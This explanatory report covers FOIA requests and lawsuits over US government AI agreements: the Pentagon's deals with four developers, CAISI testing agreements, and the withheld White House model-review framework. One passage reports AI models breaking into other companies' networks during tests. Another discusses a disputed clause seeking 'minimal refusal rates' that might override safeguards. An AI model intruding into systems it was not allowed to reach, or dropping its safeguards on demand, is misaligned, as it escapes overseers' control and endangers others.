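The department's 2025 awards to four AI developers took this form, although officials also called them contracts. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" worth $200 million, of which the department committed just under $2 million at the time. A department notice the following month describes Anthropic's award in the same words, and Anthropic's own announcement uses nearly the same description. HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, reproduces the official notice for Google's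 award, which also uses this wording.

The evidence that xAI's agreement is an OTA is less direct. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced all four deals together as "contract awards". Toh and Ayoub count all four as OTAs, and it would be odd for the office to have used a different form for one of them. The official notices give agreement numbers for the other three. A requester who cites the agreement number avoids any argument over whether a request for "contracts" includes an OTA.

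These agreements are the best test so far of how the department interprets the five-year rule. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages that the department released in a FOIA lawsuit, little more than a year after the awards. The request covered only final, signed documents (The Intercept, 2026). The department evidently did not consider a signed OTA secret for five years.

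It heavily redacted many of the pages. According to The Intercept, it cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality for withholding descriptions of work that later amendments added. Corporate confidentiality could refer to Exemption 4, section 4021, or both.

OpenAI has since signed at least one more OTA, with US Cyber Command in October 2025, for up to $3.5 million. HigherGov lists the agreement's purpose only as "AI platform training", which could mean anything from adapting a model to teaching staff to use it.

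### Speed against oversight

The argument about attracting new firms fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which were young companies with little history of military work, better than it fits Google. According to Toh and Ayoub, Google was already one of four companies sharing a 2022 Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

The department also can't show how well OTAs work. GAO found that the department knew it had spent about $2 billion on production OTAs in fiscal year 2024, but didn't track how often a prototype led to a standard production contract. The department therefore couldn't assess how far OTAs were producing things troops could use. It agreed to start tracking those contracts.

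Some of the critics' evidence has a similar problem. Toh and Ayoub write that most OTA money has gone to large, established defence contractors. Readers cannot confirm or refute this from GAO's figures for 2021 to 2024. About $24.5 billion of the $62.9 billion total went to four organisations that manage groups of companies and pass most of the money on to members, and GAO's table does not show who finally received it.

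The critics' best-known example is an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft developed for the Army under an OTA worth up to $21.9 billion. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials had not set basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it. The Army later scaled the programme back. It is unclear how much the use of an OTA contributed to the programme's problems. Defense officials told GAO that even a well-written OTA can't make up for poor planning, and the OTA did not prevent the inspector general from auditing the project.

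Officials' decisions when moving from prototypes to production are better evidence for the critics. GAO looked at 18 weapon programmes that had used prototype OTAs, and ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said that standard contracts could give them a better view of a company's costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. GAO did not choose the programmes to be representative, but these officials like OTAs for early work and still see drawbacks in using them later.

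Switching to a standard contract restores much of the usual paperwork, which should help requesters, but it doesn't necessarily restore competition. If companies competed for the original prototype deal, the Department of Defense may give the production work to the winner without a new competition. On the day it announced OpenAI's award, the department also announced a noncompetitive contract of up to $96 million for Booz Allen Hamilton to put wireless networks on Navy support ships, citing the exception for work that follows a prototype OTA.

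In a 2021 act, Congress dropped a condition that had limited research OTAs to cases where a standard contract was not "feasible or appropriate", but it also told the department to set up a public database of individual OTAs, with an exception for national security.

### Cooperative research agreements

A CRADA lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment and know-how for a research project. The partner may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code sets two secrecy rules for these agreements, only one of which has a five-year limit.

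The rule for information that the company supplies has no time limit. Under the statute, no "trade secrets or commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential" that the government obtains from the company "shall be disclosed". The statute uses Exemption 4's definition, so it protects no more information than that exemption does, but it requires agencies to withhold what the exemption only allows them to withhold. Because it forbids disclosure outright, it also avoids the circular argument over the Trade Secrets Act, so an agency that relies on it probably doesn't have to show foreseeable harm.

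The five-year rule covers the results of the joint work. For up to five years after the information is developed, the laboratory's director "may provide appropriate protections against the dissemination" of it, including an exemption from FOIA. The information must be such that it would count as confidential business information if a company had supplied it. This protection goes well beyond Exemption 4, which doesn't normally cover what the government's own staff produce. Since 2021 an agency has been able to extend it to 30 years in total for technologies that need that long to reach the market. The statute gives nuclear technology as an example.

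| Rule | What it protects | How long | Can the agency choose to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Proposals, and confidential business plans and technical information, from companies seeking an award | Five years from receipt | Yes, unless another law forbids it |
| CRADA: company information | The partner's confidential business information | No limit | No |
| CRADA: joint results | Results that would be confidential if a company had supplied them | Up to five years, or 30 in special cases | Yes |

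Neither CRADA rule covers the agreement itself. If the agreement contains the partner's confidential information, the laboratory would have to black that out. But the parties' names, the subject of the research and what each side will contribute are not automatically secret. The protection for results also depends on a decision by the director, so a requester can ask whether the director made one and what it covers.

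### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It announced its first agreements with developers in August 2024, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls each a "Memorandum of Understanding".

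Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* summarizes them but doesn't include their text or specify their legal form. CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

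NIST added that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI plan. The trade publication MeriTalk identified these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. At least seven texts should therefore exist: two originals, two revisions and three new agreements. Comparing an original with its revision would show what the administration wanted to change.

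As far as is publicly known, nobody has obtained any of these texts under FOIA, and no court has ruled on a request for them. The government might well withhold them all, as it did with the records of the White House's framework for reviewing models.

Calling an agreement a "Memorandum of Understanding" does not by itself justify withholding anything, but the agreement could still be a CRADA. The statute defines a CRADA by its substance, as "any agreement" in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner each contribute resources to specified research. An arrangement in which CAISI supplies the testers and a developer supplies the model could fit that definition.

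If the agreements are CRADAs, CAISI could withhold many of its own test findings for up to five years. If they are not, it would need another basis for withholding them, such as classification. The law on sharing cybersecurity information might also protect some of what developers hand over. The CRADA statute requires each agency to keep a record of all its CRADAs, so a sensible first request would be for NIST's record, which would show whether the developers are in it.

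CAISI has published some of its work. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 NIST referred readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after CAISI's tests (NIST, 2025). Because the companies wrote those posts, readers learn mainly about flaws that the companies had fixed and were willing to discuss.

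Disclosure could lead developers to stop cooperating, and a detailed account of how to misuse an unprotected model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. These are mainly reasons to withhold test results, and much weaker reasons to withhold the clauses that determine when CAISI gets access to a model, what it may publish and whether the developer can object.

### When executives advise the government

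Companies also influence policy through official advisory bodies, and the main question is whether transparency law applies to these bodies. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission met in private, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, asked for its records and then sued.

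The government argued that FOIA didn't apply because the commission only gave advice and had no power of its own. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the government. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described the commission as an independent establishment of that kind. He concluded that FOIA therefore applied to the commission, whatever powers it had.

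The second dispute was over the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open most of them to the public and make their documents available. The government now argued that a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. In June 2020 McFadden rejected that argument too, and held that the commission had to comply with both laws. The commission then began holding public meetings, and published its final report in 2021.

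The two rulings are trial court decisions, which don't bind other judges, and the first depended on the wording Congress used for this particular commission, so other advisory bodies could still fall outside FOIA. The advisory committee law doesn't apply to groups made up entirely of federal employees, which probably excludes the TRAINS Taskforce, made up of experts from different agencies whom CAISI convenes to give feedback on its testing.

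The 1972 law also applies only to groups, so a company that advises officials on its own doesn't have to do so in public. The Intercept reported that all four of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements provide for developers to comment on the department's AI strategy. Schmidt's commission eventually had to discuss such questions in open meetings, but an outsider who wants to know what a developer told the Pentagon under one of these agreements has to file a FOIA request for the briefing papers.

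## Released records: the Pentagon's contracts with four AI developers

The Department of Defense's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the best example so far of what a FOIA lawsuit can reveal about AI developers. The Intercept brought the suit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and published its findings on 8 September 2026. The records it received include the original agreements, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments.

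The Intercept's main article doesn't say when the request or the lawsuit was filed, but the documents' dates give a rough idea of how long release took. The original terms became public almost fourteen months after the awards were announced in July 2025. The newest document in the articles, an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026, came out in a little over six months, which is quick by the department's standards.

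The Intercept is not neutral about OpenAI, which it sued in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. The case is still going on. But Biddle links to copies of the most disputed documents, so readers can check the quotations themselves.

### What the announcements left out

In 2025 neither the department nor the companies gave much detail about the deals. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* gives the official description of OpenAI's task as building prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise areas". It also lists a few of OpenAI's own examples, such as analysing data on military purchases and defending against cyberattacks. xAI announced its award and the availability of its products for purchase together, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

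The public award record also doesn't show that amendments to OpenAI's agreement added new work, including the use of its models on classified networks. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of government data on the agreement, lists only two changes since the award: a one-year extension and a one-dollar increase in the potential value, to $1,999,999.

The agreements describe a much closer relationship than a software purchase. The companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four also accepted a section on sharing information, which The Intercept found applies to both the Pentagon and the companies.

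| What the department may give the companies | What the companies agreed to give the department |
|---|---|
| Datasets for testing models on military tasks | Access to their best language models |
| Briefings on military missions and threats | Briefings on how well models perform and what they may soon do |
| Its plans for adopting AI | Comments on its AI strategy |

Some of this is ordinary, since customers often tell suppliers their plans and the department could hardly get useful prototypes without explaining its problems. But these suppliers also advise the department on how to adopt the kind of product they sell, and they may learn its plans before competitors outside the group do. Nothing in the 2025 announcements indicated either the advice or the possible early access.

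Google also agreed to give the Pentagon classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join military staff in tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate real situations. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this seemed to be the first explicit account of how much the developers and the Pentagon work together.

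Goodfriend also argued that the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have set, because the companies had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. I give that phrase less weight. The agreements list it among the areas where the companies would refine their models, along with intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and it could refer to a supply truck as well as an armed drone. The phrase is compatible with a ban on autonomous weapons but doesn't establish one.

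In what may be the most contentious provision, the companies agreed to forecast the dangers of their own upcoming models so that new capabilities would not surprise the department. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, called this a conflict of interest. Khlaaf said the developers' past forecasts had offered little evidence and tended to stress risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf wanted independent assessments instead, and pointed to recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

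The developers have a conflict of interest, but the department would have trouble doing without their forecasts, because a developer knows what it is training long before anyone else does. The public also learned of the break-ins that Khlaaf cited from the companies themselves, which suggests that they do report some embarrassing facts. Whether anyone checks the forecasts is a more important question. CAISI tests some models before release, so the government has at least one other source, but the reported contract terms do not show whether the department compares the forecasts with CAISI's results.

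The agreements also don't show whether any of these briefings and exercises took place. To find out, a requester would need the slides, attendance lists and forecasts that the companies produced. The department likely holds many of these as agency records, and the five-year secrecy rule for proposals probably doesn't cover them. Exemption 4 would be a greater obstacle, especially for forecasts about unreleased models.

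### OpenAI's February amendment

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over amendments to the original contracts. The department wanted to use the companies' models on its classified networks, and Anthropic would not agree without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in November, as Krumins and Ligon (2026) note in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

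OpenAI reportedly finalised its own deal on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "definitely rushed". On 28 February the company defended the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the administration's newer name for the Department of Defense. It said the deal had better guarantees than Anthropic's original contract because OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, its own safety measures would stay in place, and company staff with security clearances would stay "in the loop".

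The wording of such a deal matters more than it would in most purchases. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), says that contracts, rather than laws or regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. A department directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the department can rewrite that directive itself, while it would normally need a company's consent to change a limit in a contract.

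The amendment that The Intercept obtained supports part of what OpenAI had said. It provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government staff set up and use the system. The department can send them to "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components", which include the headquarters that run military operations, so OpenAI personnel may be close to the work. But the clause as reported covers only helping staff set up and use the system, not checking what they use it for.

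A section headed "System Oversight" may explain how compliance is checked, but the department redacted all of it. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI may inspect how the military uses its models or stop a use it objects to. OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. That may well be true, but outsiders have to take the company's word for how anyone would enforce those limits.

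A requester has reasonable grounds to challenge this redaction. The section on oversight probably contains some sentences that are neither military nor commercial secrets, and the department must release those. OpenAI has also publicly quoted some of the contract's language. If any of that language comes from this section, the department can't withhold it as confidential business information.

The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that their deals lack one, because the department had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

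### The agreements still missing

The original agreements are now the best-documented part of the relationship. The public knows much less about the later deals, which put the models on classified networks.

| Agreement | Date | What the public had by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreements with all four developers | June and July 2025 | Text with redactions |
| OpenAI's amendment P00003 | Signed 6 February 2026 | A redacted text that may be a draft |
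| xAI's terms for classified networks | February 2026 | No released text |
| OpenAI's terms for classified networks | 27 February 2026 | Text without the oversight section |
| Google's terms for classified networks | 27 April 2026 | No released text |
| Agreements with eight companies for classified networks | Announced 1 May 2026 | A press release |

Google amended its existing contract to make the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company said the amendment gave the Pentagon access through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Four days later the Pentagon announced that Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle had signed agreements. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding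 Anthropic* (2026) quotes the announcement's only condition on how the military may use the models: "lawful operational use".

The number of documents is unclear, because the May announcement may refer to eight new agreements, or partly to amendments that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already signed. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight, whether OpenAI's terms in May were the same as those of February, and whether the department had offered any of these companies terms that it had refused Anthropic. She wrote that Congress, despite earlier requests, had received no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" condition. Two months later The Intercept published part of one of the texts she had requested.

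The later amendments are redacted, so readers can see that the project grew but not what it became. The released records also don't include OpenAI's deal with US Cyber Command. According to the newsletter writer Jack Poulson, that deal was active in March, when OpenAI said the department had promised not to use its services in intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). The deal doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, but it might have been relevant to people reading the statement.

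Future releases could reveal less under a Pentagon proposal for a blanket FOIA exemption for "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive material that isn't classified. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) joined other groups in opposing the proposal in July 2026.

### Did OpenAI agree to "minimal refusal rates"?

Biddle found the request for "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the model should seldom decline an instruction, in a heavily redacted document that expands OpenAI's original agreement. The document is labelled P00003, so it is probably the third amendment.

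At first sight, OpenAI appears to have accepted the clause. The FOIA request covered only final, signed documents and explicitly excluded drafts, and none of the released documents is labeled a draft. The department also released a separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, in which OpenAI appears to accept the contents of an expanded P00003.

The reporters asked the government to confirm that they had the final text of the contract. A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that it was the final, signed and executed version. The reporters also contacted OpenAI. Hours after confirming the text, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

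Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then called The Intercept and suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the FOIA release and the contract the parties had signed. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document seemed to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also denied that the final agreement contained the clause.

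The dispute appears unresolved. Neither the department nor OpenAI seems to have published the executed P00003 by early December 2026, and The Intercept doesn't seem to have reported receiving it.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Successive drafts of an amendment can carry the same number, so the February signatures could belong to a later text without the clause. OpenAI would also take a considerable risk by denying it signed something that a judge might soon order the department to release. But the department had the files, chose this document in response to a request for final texts, and stood by it until OpenAI heard about it. I lean towards OpenAI's account, mainly because the denial is so specific, but only the signed text would settle the question.

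Few dispute that the department wanted the clause, which Evans described as wording "proposed by the Department". This is a significant fact about the government's aims, whichever text OpenAI signed. A request that succeeded in excluding drafts would have missed it.

The department's intent is harder to establish because redactions cover most of the text around the clause. The department might have wanted only to stop the model from rejecting legitimate military questions, such as a bomb disposal team's questions about explosives. Or it might have wanted the model to carry out instructions that OpenAI's safeguards would normally block. A clause that broad would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later claim that it would keep running its safety measures as it thought best. Even if OpenAI did sign the clause on 6 February, the amendment three weeks later could have replaced it.

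Other requesters can avoid some of this confusion by asking for each amendment together with its signature page and everything it incorporates, and by asking the agency to confirm in writing which version is final. If the agency can't produce a matching set, the requester can ask the FOIA judge to order another search for the signed text, though the judge wouldn't normally decide which text binds OpenAI.

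Requesters can also ask separately for the drafts that the agency and the company exchanged. Exemption 5 covers the government's internal papers, so it should be harder to apply to a draft that officials have already sent to an outside company. The company could still object under Exemption 4 to the release of its own proposals. A reporter with both the drafts and the signed text could see what each side asked for and gave up, which is often more informative than the final wording.

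### Why a contract doesn't show how the military used a model

Even a complete and unredacted contract would record only what the parties promised each other. It might show that the department may use a model for intelligence analysis, but not which unit used it, what staff asked it or whether anyone acted on the answers.

In February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, which it reached through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Axios also reported that the military used Claude in the raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's own $200 million agreement would be the wrong place to look for an account of that use. Some relevant terms may be in a private contract between Anthropic and Palantir, which FOIA covers only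 if an agency obtained and controls a copy.

Formal documents can also suggest that the military has stopped using a product when it hasn't. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's order to stop using the company's services.

The developers may not know how the military uses their models. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know, The Intercept reported. Officials had told Axios that it was unworkable for the military to argue with Anthropic over individual uses, before or after the fact. If that view prevails, even a lawsuit that forced a developer to open its files might reveal little about particular operations.

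The department's public figures measure how much staff use AI, but not what they use it for. In May it said that more than 1.3 million employees had used AI tools in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Senator Warren objected that the department had offered no other evidence of success. She asked whether staff use AI at any stage of choosing targets, how they check its accuracy, and whether they use it to analyse bulk data about Americans.

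Records such as system logs, test reports and targeting files would answer these questions. The department would probably classify most of those from combat, and Exemption 1 would then let it withhold them. Requesters might do better asking for unclassified material, such as instructions to staff, training slides and accuracy tests on invented cases. The contracts can help them choose what to ask for. For example, OpenAI's engineers can work at military headquarters, so there may be records of where the department has posted them and what tasks it gave them.

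### Other lawsuits over government AI

Several groups have requested records specifically about how agencies use AI, and most have obtained less. In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA, the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) seeks records on how the NSA uses AI and what this means for Americans' civil rights. Fourteen months later, the parties in two lawsuits about AI at the NSA and the Department of Defense, one of them apparently the ACLU's, were still negotiating over requests or had only begun to exchange documents, according to Mealey's *Parties* (2025).

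A journalist's suit over the Pentagon's use of AI shows how much material a broad request can reach. The department withheld 5,000 pages under an exemption for critical infrastructure. In September 2024 a federal judge in Washington found that it had not adequately explained how the request related to critical infrastructure, according to Mealey's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). The judge rejected both sides' requests for judgment and did not order the department to release the pages, leaving it free to offer a better explanation.

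Other agencies have been slow to answer requests. Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, asked four of them in June and July 2025 for records on the use of AI in writing regulations. It sued on 1 October, alleging that they had failed to respond, according to Mintz (2025), a law firm. The defendants included the General Services Administration and the White House budget office. Democracy Forward's *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used* announces another suit, also filed after several unanswered requests, against the housing and state departments over the use of AI to cut government jobs, monitor employees and visa holders, and rewrite or repeal regulations.

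Palantir has attracted similar attention because it sells data systems to many parts of the government. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sued in April 2026 after federal agencies failed to produce records it had requested about the company. Its complaint cites press reports on Palantir's government contracts and its role in handling Americans' data.

The Intercept's request was narrower than most of these because it asked for signed contracts with named companies, which an agency can find without first deciding what counts as "using AI". This probably helped, although the cases differ in too many other ways to be sure. A request about how an agency uses AI is more likely to involve many offices, classified systems and disputes over definitions, but it may be the only way to learn what a contract leaves out.

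The War Horse's lawsuit over senior military officials' use of generative AI comes closest to asking for the officials' conversations with chatbots. If an official types a question into a chatbot for work, the question and answer can be agency records if the department keeps and controls them. If only the chatbot's supplier keeps the conversation, The War Horse would have to show that the department controls the supplier's copy.

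## Withheld records: the White House framework for reviewing AI models

The Department of Defense released its AI agreements with much of the text blacked out. In October 2026, four other federal bodies withheld in full 30 records about the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models before their release. The Protect Democracy Project, the nonprofit that had sued for the records, received a list of them instead. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from the executive order behind it and from people briefed on White House meetings.

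### From an executive order to an unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. The order gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work with the government to find and fix software vulnerabilities. It gave them 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities for deciding when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

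Officials had the same 60 days to write a "voluntary framework" for developers. Participating developers would give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before providing it to anyone else. The framework would also provide for selecting trusted partners, the organisations that get a model before its general release. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the order classifies the tests but not the framework.

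The order creates no mandatory licence or preclearance, as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stresses in its summary. The legal website Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created either, because the order cites no existing law authorising such a requirement.

Ten days later the government showed that it could restrict access to AI models without the framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models, which led to a worldwide suspension of access to both. According to Protect Democracy, nobody had used this export-control power on access to an AI model before. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a group of trusted partners whom the government did not name, and the bureau lifted the controls on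 30 June.

Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these episodes as evidence that the programme is voluntary only in name. They do suggest that a developer would think hard before refusing a request. But both began before officials had finished the framework, so we can't infer from them what it requires.

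On 14 July the White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, and said it had already begun receiving vulnerability reports. The announcement did not identify the participating companies, their terms or the programme's legal authority, but a senior official acknowledged that GOLD EAGLE relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. The official said that if Congress let the act expire, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

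The framework was due by 1 August. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that it was finished but would not describe it. The official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that on 4 August officials went through the text with more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

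Some of the terms reached the press within a day. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) takes other details from Axios. During a 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the developer's own employees would have only restricted access to it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

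These details all come from unnamed people and leave large gaps. In mid-October, the unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The requests and the lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. It asked for the terms of both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and for records identifying the companies involved and the legal authority for each. It said it did not want the classified tests. The choice of agencies was sensible because FOIA covers all four but not the National Security Council.

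The requests did not cover the June directive to Anthropic. Anyone who requests it may face a different secrecy statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law protects information about licence applications and licensing decisions unless the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest. It is unclear whether an order that leads a company to suspend a model counts as a licensing decision.

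Protect Democracy asked all four agencies to expedite the requests, and none agreed within the ten days the law allows. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". This explanation had some merit, since its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) shows a backlog of 144 requests for April to June, which is a lot for a small office. But ONCD processed 110 requests in those three months and received only 13, so it was reducing the backlog quickly.

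The science office asked for its request to be delivered another way, which restarted its response period on 25 August. The other two agencies did not answer. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline at three of the agencies. It could sue that early because FOIA lets a requester challenge a refusal to expedite in court. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order, that would require searches by 15 September and records with a Vaughn index by 30 September.

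The science office responded first, although its response period had started last. By 15 September it had released 132 pages with nearly everything redacted. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages revealed little beyond the involvement of Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer.

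That same day Protect Democracy narrowed its request. According to Bot Mutiny, it now sought only the framework's text, any terms for GOLD EAGLE that the government had given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. The narrower request got an answer in about six weeks, but Protect Democracy had given up its general request for records identifying the companies that take part in either programme or that officials had considered for them.

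On 30 October ONCD replied for all four agencies, withholding all 30 records (60 pages) and claiming that it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Such agreements in FOIA lawsuits normally settle when an agency will respond, not what it will release, so the government did not necessarily break this one. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

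### What the list of records reveals

The Vaughn index is the most informative thing the lawsuit has produced so far.

| Record | Date | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

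The first entry confirms that the framework exists as a single short document and that officials had a text one day before the deadline. Seven pages would be enough for definitions, a timetable and some conditions of access, but hardly for detailed test procedures, which are probably in the classified material. The title repeats the word "voluntary" but doesn't show what happens to a developer that declines.

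The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing partners for early access before they had finished the rules for doing it. The latest is from 17 September, almost seven weeks after the framework's date. The practice appears to have been routine, with 28 messages in twelve weeks, or more than two a week.

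The count does not show how many partners there are, because one message could name many organisations and several messages could concern the same one. Arthur Rothrock, whose litigation-software company lost access to Anthropic's models in June, said in a court declaration that the reported number of approved organisations was around a hundred. The index contains no refusals, but Protect Democracy had asked only for documents identifying the partners, so officials may have turned other organisations down in messages outside the request.

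According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes all the messages as clearing partners for a "covered model", yet officials had until August to develop the classified tests that determine which models are covered. Officials may have had the tests ready early, or the index, written in October, may apply the new label to older decisions.

The government cites the draft executive order as its record on the legal authority for both programmes. The draft dates from nine days before the president signed the final order and seven weeks before GOLD EAGLE's launch. It reportedly includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives the executive branch legal advice. Possibly nobody wrote a separate legal opinion on the framework or GOLD EAGLE, but Protect Democracy did not ask the Justice Department, which could have one in its files.

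The index lists no document described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. This is a little surprising, since the order put the Treasury, one of the four agencies, in charge of the clearinghouse. The companies may have joined without written terms, or another agency may have sent the terms. The search may also have missed them, which Protect Democracy could reasonably raise with the judge.

### Can an agency classify a record after someone asks for it?

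Exemption 1 protects only properly classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, an official with the necessary authority must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

The general order lets an agency classify information after receiving a FOIA request for it, provided the government has not already officially made it public. The agency must then decide document by document, and its head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part personally or direct the work. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or delay the release of information that doesn't need protection.

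These rules matter because of the official's remark on 3 August. If the framework was unclassified then and someone classified it later, they did so either in the four days before Protect Democracy's request or after it. The remark is not conclusive, because the official was anonymous and spoke of "things" being unclassified. In context that surely meant the framework, but it isn't a formal statement about it. A press comment also can't declassify a document.

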